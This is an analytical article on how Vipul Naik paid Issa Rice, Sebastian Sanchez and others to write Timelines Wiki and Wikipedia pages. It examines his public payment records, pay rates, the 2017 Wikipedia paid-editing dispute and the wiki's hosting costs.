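# How Vipul Naik paid for the Timelines Wiki, and what his public payment records show

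## Who paid for the timelines and how the payment records work

The Timelines Wiki is a public website of chronologies. Each page gives the history of one subject in a table, with one dated event per row. Some subjects are unrelated, such as Bitcoin, immunology and the adoption of electricity, but a good number are closely connected. These include AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm; OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety; and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good. Issa Rice has hosted the wiki since it opened in March 2017. Vipul Naik paid contractors, including Rice, to write much of it, and he published the tasks and payments on his own website, the contract-work portal.

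Naik wrote timelines himself before he paid others to. In December 2016 he traced the paid timeline pages back to some he had made in 2014 about technology companies. He also kept writing alongside his contractors. When he paid Rice for the Timeline of economic statistics in November 2017, Naik had written about half of the page himself.

Rice, who is as much a programmer as a writer, took occasional tasks from 2015 and regular ones from early 2016. On Rice's page of the portal, Naik lists $32,939.37 in payments for individual tasks. About a third of that is for coding, and only $2,598 is for creating timeline pages. Naik writes in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing* that his friend Sebastian Sanchez started after seeing an April 2016 call for people to write Wikipedia articles. Sanchez later moved to the Timelines Wiki, where Rice sometimes drew up an outline for him to fill in.

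### Naik's reasons and his money

Naik gave his reasons in spring 2016, when he was looking for writers. He wanted someone to gather information scattered across many sources, so that the next person with the same question would not spend several hours finding it. His main example was global health, where donors were giving large sums to charities and, he thought, had very little readable history of the field. He also expected the pages on migration, his main interest, to help his own research.

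Naik's way of paying followed from his general belief in payment "based on performance but flexible as to the specifics", and he tried several versions of it on Wikipedia before the Timelines Wiki existed. Where he explains this, he gives no reason for making the payments public, but he refers readers to the portal for the current figures.

Naik writes in *Contract work* that the funding began in 2015 and totaled about $175,000 by December 2021. Rice's page accounts for roughly $75,000 of that, so more than half of the money went to other people. Rice's task payments include $5,848.75 for the Timelines Wiki. His total also covers work on a database of charitable donations, a directory of AI safety researchers and much else.

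Naik probably used his own money. He writes throughout in the first person ("I have funded"), and in 2016 he mentioned a day job and said he was spending less than he could afford because he could not find enough writers. None of this identifies the income behind the payments. The portal also lists a payer for each task, and three other people and two organisations paid $1,788.85 of the total for Rice's tasks, about 5 percent.

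### Reading an entry

Rice's page opens with a short profile and tables of his total pay, broken down by year and then by kind of payment, type of work, topic, venue (the site or project the work was for) and format. Monthly versions of most of these tables come next, followed by a running balance and a list of every task, newest first. In the copy of 29 December 2025, the latest task is from 25 June 2025.

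The portal's data and code are also public on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and the history of changes to them. Rice's page links to the file that holds his task list, so a reader can look up when someone changed an entry. Rice wrote part of the portal's code, and Naik paid him $135 in October 2017 for the graphs of payments over time and smaller sums later for other improvements. Some of the entries on Rice's page are therefore for work on the portal itself.

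Each task entry has eleven fields. This is the one for the Timeline of OpenAI:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task venue | Timelines wiki | The site or project |
| Task type | Timelines page creation | The kind of work |
| Task receptacle | Timeline of OpenAI | The page that holds the result |
| Completion date | 8 May 2018 | When Rice finished |
| Payer | Vipul Naik | Whoever paid for the task |
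| Payment | $100.00 | The task payment |
| Topic | AI safety | A subject label |
| Format | Timeline | The form of the output |
| Time spent | (blank) | Hours and minutes logged |
| Effective pay per hour | (blank) | Payment divided by time |
| Notes | Link to the completed version, saved at 23:02 UTC; 28,771 bytes; 37 rows | Terms, evidence, anything unusual |

The notes are the most useful part of this entry because they link to a specific saved version of the page. Wiki software gives each saved version its own number, and the link includes that number, so it opens the page as it stood on the evening of 8 May 2018, even if people have edited it since. A reader can count the rows, check the references and decide whether the work was worth $100, or about $2.70 a row.

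The entry doesn't include hours worked, so the hourly pay can't be calculated. It also doesn't include a reason for the $100 price or show whether Naik and Rice agreed on it beforehand. Naik was also paying Rice a stipend that spring, on top of task payments and not tied to any one task, so $100 is not the full cost of having him write the page.

### Money owed and money paid

The portal lists what a contractor has earned separately from what the contractor has received. For Rice, Naik lists $79,995.78 as "payment awarded" from March 2015 to June 2025. Of this, 57 percent is stipends, 41 percent is task payments, and the rest is commissions and royalties. Rice has received $80,330.23, including $63,000 by check and nearly all the rest through PayPal.

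The running balance shows that Rice was still owed $66.58 at the end of June 2025, although these two figures alone would mean he had been overpaid by $334.45. The difference is $401.03 in expenses from four months of 2016, which are listed in a separate "reimbursement due" column. The $66.58 matches his earnings for May and June 2025, as expected, since a payment in May had cleared everything up to the end of April. The page does not show what the 2016 expenses were for.

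Anyone quoting a figure for a single year has to be more careful, because there are three to choose from:

| Year | Awarded | Adjusted for deferred stipend | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $10,266.55 | $19,626.55 | $6,382.00 |
| 2017 | $36,765.10 | $27,405.10 | $31,000.00 |
| 2018 | $18,288.32 | $18,288.32 | $28,000.00 |
| All years | $79,995.78 | $79,995.78 | $80,330.23 |

The first two columns differ because Naik put off awarding $9,360 of the 2016 stipend until 2017, and the middle column counts it in 2016. The last column depends on when Rice was paid, and in these years the payments were large and irregular. In May 2016, after an advance, Rice had received about $3,085 more than he was owed. By the end of March 2018 he was owed $18,183.42, and an $18,000 payment the next month covered nearly all of it. The middle column is the sensible one to use for measuring what a year's work cost.

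### Errors and gaps

The accounts are mostly consistent. The amounts for each kind of payment add up to the total, the amounts from each payer add up to the total for task payments, and the balance is correct to the cent. The mistakes are in the notes and the summary tables.

One is in an entry of 21 January 2020, for work on the portal's own database queries. The note gives the payment as the larger of $125 and $8.50 an hour for 3.17 hours, which is $125. But Naik lists a payment of $50, and the total for that month uses $50 too. The note may have been copied from a Timelines Wiki entry six days earlier, which has the same formula and $125 minimum, and for which Rice did get $125. The $50 also matches the minimum in an October 2018 entry for work on the portal. So the payment is probably right and the note wrong, but this can't be confirmed from the entry alone.

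The wiki's hosting fee is harder to explain. The entry for 2022 gives $240 for the year, at $20 a month. The entry for 2023 gives $220 and describes this as a rise from $180, though it is a cut from the 2022 fee. Perhaps the $180 leaves out server bills that the older fee covered, since the 2023 note treats those bills as a separate reimbursement. Or someone may have taken the number from the entry for late 2019, where $180 is the hosting fee for part of a year. Records of the reimbursements would help to show which explanation is right, but the running balance lists none after 2016, and the payments from 2023 to 2025 exactly match Rice's listed earnings, so they don't include any. Either the reimbursements were paid outside these accounts or nobody entered them.

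Some errors are small. In July 2021 Rice got $1.14 for three minutes at $9.50 an hour, which should have come to 48 cents. Two later entries at the same rate list $1.14 for seven minutes, so the error is likely in the time. The July entry still shows an "effective pay per hour" of $22.80. That column is unreliable for any very short task. The latest entry on the page is one minute of work at a stated $12 an hour, but because of rounding its effective rate is $14.40.

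The summary tables have bigger gaps. The venue amounts add up to $32,507.43, which is $431.94 less than the total printed beneath them. The difference exactly matches four tasks for a site called the Learning subwiki, which has no line in the table. The topic table has no line for AI safety, although the OpenAI entry and many others have that label. Its line for artificial intelligence shows only $11.50, for half an hour of testing ChatGPT in 2023. A note above the table warns that the list is incomplete, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that Naik had paid Rice almost nothing for work on AI. The only safe way to get these totals is to add up the task entries.

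Rice's page lists 22 new timelines, 20 of them from 2017 and 2018, but logs hours for only one, the Timeline of effective altruism, which took 20 hours. For the others, readers can work out how much Naik paid per row but not Rice's hourly pay.

### Checking the work, exposing the worker

Readers can make these checks only because Naik published his records, which include entries that a funder who wanted only to look good would have left out. Some cover projects that he and Rice abandoned or reading that led to nothing public, and one covers a Timeline of private foundations that stopped at 15 of its planned 60 rows because Rice lost interest. Some payments are still hard to check. About $4,934 of Rice's task payments have no venue, and some of those tasks were private conversations or reviews of private documents, with no finished page to compare with the price.

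Most of the privacy lost is the contractor's. Anyone can see what Rice earned from this work each month for ten years, next to his contact details and his accounts on other sites. The entries for 2018 include research into his own career options. Some figures are also easy to misread. One entry from October 2017 lists 113 hours of reading on development economics for $300, or $2.65 an hour. A future employer may miss the note explaining that the money supplemented his stipend, which was then $1,500 a month.

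Rice knew about the publication, since he wrote code for it. His page doesn't show whether he could have refused it and kept the work. Naik also discloses a little about himself (in 2025 he paid Rice to process logs of his sleep and diet), but he chose the arrangement and controls the site.

A narrower version of the payment records would have kept most of the benefit. To judge the OpenAI timeline, a reader needs the price, the link and the row count, but not Rice's income for that month. Listing only task payments would badly understate what Naik spent, because stipends are more than half of what Rice earned, but a yearly figure for the stipends would be enough to fix that.

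## 2015 to March 2017: paid Wikipedia articles and the move to a separate wiki

Naik began paying people to write for Wikipedia in April 2015, almost two years before the Timelines Wiki opened. Rice was drafting his first article, on the media company A Plus, when someone else published one, so he merged his work into theirs and Naik paid him $20. His next Wikipedia task was an article on Form 1040, the main US income tax return, which he finished on December 31 for $400. This brought his Wikipedia earnings for 2015 to $420. He earned $2,823 from Wikipedia work in 2016 and $903 in the first nine weeks of 2017, but nothing after that.

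In 2016 Rice created 25 Wikipedia pages for $1,823, or about $73 each. He began with more pages on tax forms and moved on to global health, poverty and philanthropy. Payments ranged from $25 to $190 per page. The highest was for the Timeline of global health and included a $20 bonus for completing it. The other two timelines, on deworming and on the evaluation of nonprofits, were also among the five most expensive pages.

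*Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, Naik's April 2016 call for contractors, linked to lists of pages he had assigned, with a price for each. He said some people had also received money for pageviews or for being generally available, but he thought the listed prices were a reasonable guide to what a writer would earn from one more page. They probably were for someone starting in 2016, but a year earlier they would have been a very poor guide for Alex K. Chen, another of his contractors.

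### Royalties and commissions

In these accounts, a royalty is a payment at a fixed rate per unit of something Naik counts later, usually pageviews. Rice received one cent per view of the Cause Prioritization Wiki, his site about which problems most deserve money and attention. That came to $166 for about 16,600 views between January 2015 and February 2017. His only other royalty was $6 for "payout patience", calculated as $1 for every $1,000 above $12,000 in the delayed $18,000 payment of April 2018.

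Chen did much better, earning $571 for tasks and $5,636.38 in royalties from April to December 2015. In 2016, Chen's task payments rose to $2,491 and the royalties fell to $1,764.10. Rice's page doesn't include the rate or the articles behind these royalties, but Naik describes the April 2015 arrangement as payment by pageviews. Paying per view is a poor way to get articles on obscure subjects, because the writer takes the risk that nobody reads them. Naik wanted pages on subjects such as health systems strengthening, so a fixed price made more sense, though he may have had other reasons for switching to one.

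Chen's earnings are on Rice's page because Rice got a commission on them. A commission is a percentage of another contractor's earnings, apparently paid on top of them. Naik gives "Guide" as the reason for every commission. The rate was usually 10 or 15 percent, but the rate on Chen's earnings dropped from 10 percent in 2015 to 3 percent in 2016. Rice earned $480.39 in commissions on other people's tasks and $616.56 in commissions on royalties, all of them Chen's.

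"Guide" seems to mean helping a new contractor as well as finding one. Rice had no commission on Sebastian Sanchez, for example, but he helped Sanchez get started and continued to give him technical help. In August 2017 Naik paid Rice $75 for this, 15 percent of Sanchez's first $500.

Commissions brought in few writers who stayed. Between June and September 2016, Rice began earning commissions on eleven people, whose median earnings were $153, about what two articles would earn at Rice's average price. That summer, Naik recalls, an acquaintance named Ethan recruited a group of high school students through Naik's Facebook post, and they stopped when the summer ended. Naik tried again in December with a post asking for global health writers who could cope with Wikipedia's bureaucracy and would accept fairly low pay, but it brought in nobody new.

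### Paying by the grant and by the byte

Naik priced most articles individually, but he used formulas for some repetitive work. The clearest formula covered updates to Wikipedia's tables of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large US grantmaker, and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money. Rice updated the tables every month from April 2016 to February 2017 and earned $517 for it.

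By the end of 2016 the price was $5 × (1 + number of grants), up to a maximum of $50. A grant on both lists counted once. In December there were seven new grants, so Rice got $5 × 8 = $40. In February 2017 there were 21 distinct grants, so Rice got the $50 maximum instead of $110. The rule doesn't fit every month. The June 2016 payment was $27, which isn't a multiple of five, and in August Naik went over the limit by adding $10 because the data format had changed.

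This is a sensible way to pay for data entry, because Rice had no control over how many grants the foundations made and anyone could check the count. Payment for longer text is harder to get right. For timelines of technology companies, Naik seems to have paid by the number of bytes added. A byte is roughly one character of a page's source text, including the references and formatting codes. Rice completed seven updates in February 2017, and the price of each was within $1.20 of $10 plus $2 per 1,000 bytes. The table also includes two updates from March.

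| Timeline | Bytes added | $10 + $2 per 1,000 bytes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 14,582 | $39.16 | $38 |
| Pinterest | 10,072 | $30.14 | $30 |
| Snapchat | 9,452 | $28.90 | $28 |
| Twitter | 9,268 | $28.54 | $28 |
| Facebook | 7,249 | $24.50 | $25 |
| Airbnb | 6,906 | $23.81 | $23 |
| Instagram | 6,107 | $22.21 | $22 |
| GitHub | 48,282 | $106.56 | $100 |
| Reddit | 14,374 | $38.75 | $29 |

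The $2 rate is an inference from these payments. The $10 is more certain, since Naik explains in the Reddit entry that he left out the "baseline 10 dollars" because Rice hadn't finished the expansion. Without it, the formula gives $28.75, almost exactly what Rice got. Only the GitHub payment differs much from the formula, perhaps because Naik had a $100 limit or preferred a round number. He had also paid Rice $40 in August 2016 for code to estimate a timeline's value from its attributes. The formula may have come from that code, but the entry doesn't list the attributes.

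Paying by the byte rewards a writer for adding references, but it also rewards padding, and someone who shortened a bloated page would earn nothing for it. Naik didn't apply the formula to everything. In January 2017 he paid Rice $20 for repairing 11 dead links and adding three events to the Timeline of global health.

### The dispute over sponsored editing

Other Wikipedia editors had already rejected some of the work Naik paid for. Naik had paid Rice $31 for an article on Triplebyte, a technology company, which editors deleted after a formal discussion. Rice kept a copy in his userspace, the area of the site for pages under an editor's own name. In March 2016 Naik also paid Rice $20 to recover a deleted page on Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that recommends animal charities.

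In February 2017, an editor called Jytdog reverted a more expensive addition, a table of grants that Rice had put in the article on the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Rice saved the table in his userspace, where search engines could still find it, and Naik paid him $220. The entry links to the revert but doesn't include Jytdog's reason, so this may have been an ordinary disagreement about whether the article needed such a table.

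Jytdog did have an interest in paid editing, however. The Signpost (2016), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, described Jytdog as a long-standing editor on medical topics who also worked on conflicts of interest. The article covered a dispute in June 2016, when a member of Wikipedia's arbitration committee blocked Jytdog for "outing", or revealing personal information about another editor. The dispute was partly about whether volunteers could link to public job offers for Wikipedia publicity work. Naik's offers were public and under his own name, so they were easy to find.

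Naik writes that the arrangement "came to an abrupt end" in March 2017, a few weeks after the revert, because it had caused controversy among Wikipedia's editors. He refers readers to the discussions on two noticeboards, one for conflicts of interest and one for incidents that need an administrator. Wikipedia's rules gave editors two separate grounds for objecting to Naik's contractors, and his public records help answer only the first.

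That objection is about disclosure. In June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose their employer or affiliation. According to The Signpost's *Articles tagged* index, the foundation worded the rule broadly so that it could enforce it selectively and spare well-meaning editors. The portal's entries disclose more than this rule requires, but they are in the wrong place. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, in its 2024 wording, says paid editors should disclose who is paying them on their Wikipedia user pages, on the articles' talk pages, and whenever they discuss the topic. They must also link to any outside accounts they use to find paid editing work. Rice's page on the portal doesn't show whether he did any of this.

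The second objection would remain even if every contractor had disclosed everything. The guideline strongly discourages paid editors from editing affected articles directly; they should propose changes on talk pages instead. Rice edited articles directly. The guideline does not forbid this, and its wording may have been different in 2017, but routine direct editing by a group of paid writers was likely to attract attention.

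Naik had a reasonable case for the work. Most of these pages don't raise the usual worry about paid editing, that a client is buying a flattering article. LinkedIn didn't pay for its timeline, for example, nor did the tax authorities pay for the page on Form 1040. In his 2016 call for writers, he argued that Wikipedia pages on charities were often more neutral, and more informative for their length, than the charities' own websites.

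The case is weaker for the charities. Naik had created pages for three of the four top charities named by GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, and he offered to pay for a page on any organisation with an Open Philanthropy grant. An editor who knew nothing about him could easily conclude that a supporter of effective altruism was paying to expand coverage of the movement's favourite organisations. Appeals to good intentions or high pageviews can make this worse, since they look like further evidence of an agenda. Even if each page were accurate, the selection could still be lopsided.

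Rice's last paid Wikipedia edits were to the timelines of GitHub on 1 March and Reddit on 3 March. In the Reddit entry, Naik refers to the "shutdown of contract work". He also paid Rice $300 that month for research on different kinds of Wikipedia editors and software to trace an editor's history on the site. In the entries, Naik doesn't name the editors studied or connect this work to the dispute. He says much of the sponsored content remained after the experiment ended.

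From March to June 2017, and for two days that November, Rice worked on a retrospective about their experience of paid editing. Naik paid him $700 of a planned $1,000 and estimated that the rest would take about six days. The retrospective probably never appeared. Naik never paid the remaining $300, and the December 2025 copy of Rice's page still lists the document as unpublished.

### Moving to a separate wiki

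Rice and Naik were in a good position to leave Wikipedia. In November 2016 Naik had paid Rice $100 to set up regular backups of their important Wikipedia content, and he then paid $4 a week to keep them running. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy its text if they give credit. On 20 March 2017, less than three weeks after the last paid edit, Rice finished moving a batch of timelines to the new wiki, for $200.

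Rice also adapted his data on the Arnold Foundation for Naik's database of charitable donations, completing the task on 22 March for $60. The Timeline of Against Malaria Foundation, which he finished in April, includes a table of estimated costs per life saved that he and Naik had built on Wikipedia.

On the new wiki, Naik and Rice could decide for themselves which subjects deserved a page and which sources were good enough. Wikipedia requires significant coverage in reliable, independent sources before a subject gets its own article, and it doesn't allow new analysis. Rice could now write a timeline of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a small nonprofit that might not have met that standard. His timeline of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, includes a section on what the timeline is still missing.

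They gave up a lot of readers for this freedom. The best indication of a small separate wiki's likely traffic is Rice's own royalty record, in which the Cause Prioritization Wiki averages about 650 views a month across the whole site. They also lost editors who had no stake in the work. Jytdog could remove a $220 table from Wikipedia without asking Naik or Rice, but on the new wiki a critic would have to persuade one of them. Outsiders could still comment on the work elsewhere. Rice's July 2017 timeline of MIRI links to where people had shared it on Facebook and LessWrong, a discussion forum where many readers followed MIRI's work.

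## 2019 to 2026: hourly pay, upkeep and money from others

Rice earned $18,288 in 2018, $5,030 in 2019 and $397 in 2024. He earned $12,613 in total from January 2019 to June 2025, less than in 2018 alone. About two thirds of his task payments in this period were for programming, hosting and short consulting work. Naik lists only $228 for new timelines, all of it in 2022.

| Year | Total | Task payments | Stipends | Task payments for the Timelines Wiki |
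|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $18,288.32 | $7,861.35 | $10,396.97 | $1,144.00 |
| 2019 | $5,030.27 | $3,163.08 | $1,792.19 | $692.00 |
| 2020 | $2,794.63 | $1,538.80 | $1,233.27 | $425.00 |
| 2021 | $1,351.56 | $902.82 | $448.74 | $300.00 |
| 2022 | $1,324.81 | $896.41 | $428.40 | $617.63 |
| 2023 | $1,203.83 | $771.76 | $432.07 | $500.12 |
| 2024 | $396.94 | $323.90 | $73.04 | $275.00 |
| 2025, to June | $511.03 | $232.25 | $278.78 | $0.00 |

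(The totals for 2018 to 2020 also include small commissions, and $6 in royalties.)

The fall began in May 2018, when Rice's monthly stipend dropped from $1,500 to $540. By December it was $231. Lower stipends account for $8,605 of the $13,258 difference between 2018 and 2019, and lower task payments account for nearly all the rest. Rice may have wanted other work by autumn 2018, since his tasks then included planning his own career.

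In 2024, $275 of Rice's $397 was for the Timelines Wiki's upkeep, leaving $122 for everything else. His pay recovered slightly in 2025 because of work unrelated to timelines. Three quarters of that year's money was from March, when he was mostly writing code to process Naik's personal data.

### From fixed prices to hours

Rice's task payments for every month up to August 2018 add up to a whole number of dollars. From September 2018 the totals usually have odd cents, because Naik was now paying for many tasks by the hour. The rate depended on the kind of work as well as the year:

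| Work | When | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for an AI safety wiki, a separate site | June and July 2020 | $4.375 |
| Analysis of pageviews on wikiHow, a site of how-to guides | Mostly September 2018 | $7.50 |
| Timeline of effective altruism | 2022 | $7.50, plus $60 |
| Programming for the Timelines Wiki | January 2020 | $8.50, with a $125 minimum |
| Most technical work | Until 2022 | $9.50 |
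| Most technical work | From 2023 | $11.50 |
| Processing Naik's diet data | March 2025 | $12.00 |

The hourly rate for the AI safety wiki, $4.375, is much lower than the others. Rice earned $34.13 for 7.8 hours of work on it. Naik may have paid less because Rice wanted to write those pages anyway, but this is a guess.

With hourly pay, the payer bears the risk that a job takes longer than expected, and Naik sometimes limited this risk by capping the hours. The contract-work portal's *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik* includes two examples from March 2025. Rice had up to five hours to write a first script for the diet data, used all five and got $60. He then had up to two hours to add weights and volumes to the list of foods, and got $21.60 for 1 hour 48 minutes of work. The two jobs could have cost Naik at most $84.

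For some other tasks Naik paid the larger of a fixed sum and the hourly amount:

payment = max(fixed sum, hourly rate × hours)

In January 2020 Rice spent 2.88 hours on a programming task for the Timelines Wiki, at $8.50 an hour. That came to $24.48, so he received the $125 minimum instead, or about $43 an hour. The hourly rate would have raised his pay only if the task had taken more than 14.7 hours.

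This rule is generous to the contractor. Rice lost nothing by working quickly, and he had some protection if the task was much harder than it looked. But he bore part of the risk, because any hours between the third and the fourteenth would have brought him no extra pay. Naik had no protection against a very slow job unless he also set a time limit.

Naik dates a task by when Rice completed it, which makes it harder to follow rates over time using these entries. The wikiHow analysis is in the accounts for May 2020, but Rice did most of the work in September 2018. Someone who relied on the entry's date would think that Rice's rate for this sort of analysis was still $7.50 in 2020, and would put the $22.50 in the wrong year.

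### Was the pay too low?

These are low rates for a programmer. Naik had warned applicants in December 2016 that the pay was fairly low.

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, but it covers employees, not independent contractors. A contractor normally pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about 14 percent of earnings against an employee's 7.65 percent. A contractor therefore needs about $7.80 an hour to keep as much after these taxes as an employee on $7.25. Rice's usual rates of $9.50 and later $11.50 were above $7.80, the $7.50 rate was slightly below it, and the $4.375 rate was far below it. Many states also have higher minimum wages, and a contractor has no paid leave or unemployment insurance.

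The best reply to the criticism is that Naik also paid Rice stipends. From 2019 to June 2025, these added about 60 cents to every dollar Rice was paid for tasks, so the hourly rates alone understate what Naik paid for Rice's time.

How much they understate it depends on what the later stipends were for. Rice received a flat $1,500 a month until April 2018, but each monthly stipend from December 2019 to December 2022 is an exact multiple of 9 cents. From January 2023 to June 2025, 26 of the 28 stipends are multiples of 11 cents. The most likely explanation is that Naik had begun to pay the stipend by the minute, first at 9 cents ($5.40 an hour) and then at 11 cents ($6.60 an hour).

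Those minutes must include some time that Rice didn't charge to any task, since he received $12.10 in January 2025, when he had no task payments. They may also include the time he did charge for, which would raise his average hourly pay. In March 2025 he earned $197.98 for about 16.5 hours of tasks, plus a stipend of $183.70, which covers 27.8 hours at 11 cents a minute. If the 27.8 hours include the tasks, he averaged about $13.70 an hour that month. If they don't, he worked about 44 hours and averaged $8.60.

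Another reply is that Rice had a lot of freedom, and his last two timelines are good evidence of it. He stopped work on both in 2022, and Naik paid him for what he had done. For the Timeline of effective altruism, he got $60 plus $7.50 an hour for 20 hours. The $210 total, for 75 rows, comes to $10.50 an hour and $2.80 a row. For the Timeline of private foundations, he got $18 for 15 of the 60 planned rows, or $1.20 a row.

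Rice's speed on the effective altruism timeline, 3.75 rows an hour, also gives some idea of what he earned per hour on his earlier pages. At that speed, the 37 rows of the Timeline of OpenAI would have taken just under ten hours, so his $100 would have come to about $10 an hour. This estimate is rough because some histories are much harder to research than others and Rice may have worked faster in 2018.

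Few paid jobs let someone abandon a piece of writing a quarter of the way through because it has become boring. The value of that freedom depends on what else Rice could have been doing. Accepting low pay for interesting work is a reasonable choice for someone with better-paid offers, but it is less of a choice without them. By 2021 the whole arrangement was worth about $113 a month to Rice, so he can't have been living on it. The criticism is stronger for 2016 to 2018, when this work could have been most of his income.

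Overall, the pay was low for technical work and roughly in line with low-wage employment for writing.

### Keeping the wiki online

Rice continued to host the Timelines Wiki after he mostly stopped writing for it. The yearly entries for hosting and maintenance from March 2018 to December 2024 add up to $2,455, slightly less than the $2,598 he earned in total for writing timelines on the wiki.

Naik paid for nearly all of the writing in 2017 and 2018, while hosting costs recur every year. Another year at the 2024 price of $275 would bring total upkeep above the total for writing. But this comparison covers only the pages that Rice wrote. The server also holds the timelines by Sanchez and Naik, so hosting is a much smaller share of the whole wiki's cost.

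Upkeep cost an average of a little over $300 a year over the nearly eight years from the wiki's opening to the end of 2024, which is cheap for a reference site with someone on hand to fix it. Naik also paid $191.50 from 2019 to 2022 to renew the Cause Prioritization Wiki's domain name.

Naik files hosting under "Coding", so these costs are easy to miss in the summary tables. The $275 for 2024 is Rice's only "Coding" payment that year. To work out how much Naik paid for programming, readers have to subtract the hosting fees.

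A timeline of an organisation like OpenAI needs new rows every few months, but Naik clearly wasn't relying on Rice to add them. Rice earned $54.41 under "Timelines page update" over the wiki's whole history: $25 in 2018, $27 in 2019 and $2.41 in 2022. He may have made other updates without charging or during time covered by his stipend, and other people edit the wiki too.

The last payment Rice received for work related to the wiki's content was $11.15 in November 2023, for a review he delivered privately. His later payments for the wiki were only for keeping it running.

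### Sanchez's timelines

By 2019 Sebastian Sanchez seems to have been the wiki's main paid writer. A working list on the Timelines Wiki, apparently his own, covers timelines that Naik had requested, returned with comments or not yet approved. It links to Sanchez's page on the portal and to the file behind that page, and includes a reminder to remove each timeline once it appears there. The most recent date on the list is 25 June 2019, when he began expanding the Timeline of mobile telephony.

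The comments are detailed. For the Timeline of food and nutrition in India, the reviewer asked for the arrival of the potato, the use of tamarind and the cooking oils. The reviewer also wanted the 20th century divided into shorter periods, perhaps at independence and the green revolution, and the text changed to the present tense. Sanchez ticked off each request as he dealt with it. Some comments were about accuracy. The Timeline of WikiLeaks listed the Thai government blocking the site in both August and November 2010, and the reviewer asked whether this had really happened twice. It hadn't, and Sanchez noted that the November date was wrong.

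This is quality control, which a price per page or per row would not show. It depended on very few people. The reviewer was probably Naik, who was paying for the work, and another entry on the list includes a reminder to ask Rice for feedback.

Naik also had the final decision on subjects. Sanchez listed about 40 possible timelines, ranging from skin cancer to online shopping and the Chinese space programme, and asked Naik to put a cross next to any that didn't interest him. Only one was clearly about AI, an expansion of the Timeline of Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. Sanchez supported several suggestions with evidence that the website they covered was among the most popular in the world, so he was thinking about likely readers. But Naik could reject a subject or pay for it according to his own interest, regardless of its popularity.

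Rice's page has very little about what Sanchez earned after his first $500, which he had reached by August 2017. Naik had spent about $175,000 on all contractors by December 2021, including roughly $75,000 on Rice and at least $10,462 on Alex K. Chen. That leaves at most about $90,000 for Sanchez and everyone else, including the students and other short-term writers of 2016. Sanchez probably got most of it, since Naik names him and Rice as the main active contractors at the end of 2021, and Rice earned only $1,352 that year.

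Sanchez's total may be much higher now. Rice's work from 2022 to June 2025 would add only about $3,400 to the $175,000, so any large increase since then must have come from payments to other people.

### Money from other payers

Little of Rice's money after 2018 came from anyone except Naik. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative paid $593.85 in 2019, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs events and online services for the movement, paid $50. Andy Matuschak, who designs software to help people remember what they read, paid $200 in 2021. These payments make up about 11 percent of Rice's task payments from 2019 on.

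None of this money seems to have been for timelines. The $50 matches a review for the Effective Altruism Forum, and Matuschak's $200 matches work on questions and answers for Orbit, his memory tool. The Berkeley payment equals the sum of two amounts for preliminary research in the summer of 2019. In 2018, Alex Flint had paid Rice $300. Naik paid all of the stipends, and from 2022 onward he was the only payer on Rice's page.

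In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a much larger source of money for projects like this. That June it reported that one of its two main methods was regranting, in which it gave other people a budget and let them choose what to fund (Future Fund, 2022). This could have suited the Timelines Wiki well, because the wiki would have needed only one regrantor who found the timelines useful. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned.

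Rice's accounts contain no payment from the Future Fund, and any money the fund gave for Sanchez's timelines would be on Sanchez's page. The collapse had no visible effect on Rice's pay. Naik paid him $305.42 for tasks that December, close to the $339.02 he paid the previous December.

Dependence on Naik therefore increased as the sums got smaller. One person can easily keep paying a few hundred dollars a year, and someone else could take that over fairly easily. Paying a regular writer like Sanchez is a much bigger commitment, and there is no sign in Rice's accounts of another funder ready to make it. Rice's last commission for guiding another contractor was $22.56 in December 2020, so Naik doesn't seem to have brought in many new writers through Rice after that.

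### The position in 2025 and 2026

Rice's page has no payments for the Timelines Wiki in 2025, but Naik may still have been paying for it. He normally enters the year's hosting in December, so the copy of 29 December 2025 may be too early to include it. He also keeps a list of pending payments in Rice's file on GitHub for work that he hasn't yet added to the accounts.

The contract work portal was still online in March 2026, and its tables had a column for 2026. In the table for data tasks, that column contains only zeros, as do the columns for several earlier years, so having a 2026 column doesn't show that Naik had paid anyone that year. The software may add a column automatically each January.

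In August 2026 Naik's website still carried a description from December 2021, which gave the $175,000 total and named Rice and Sanchez as the main active contractors. By then Rice's involvement had come down to a few hours of work in most months and a yearly bill for the server.
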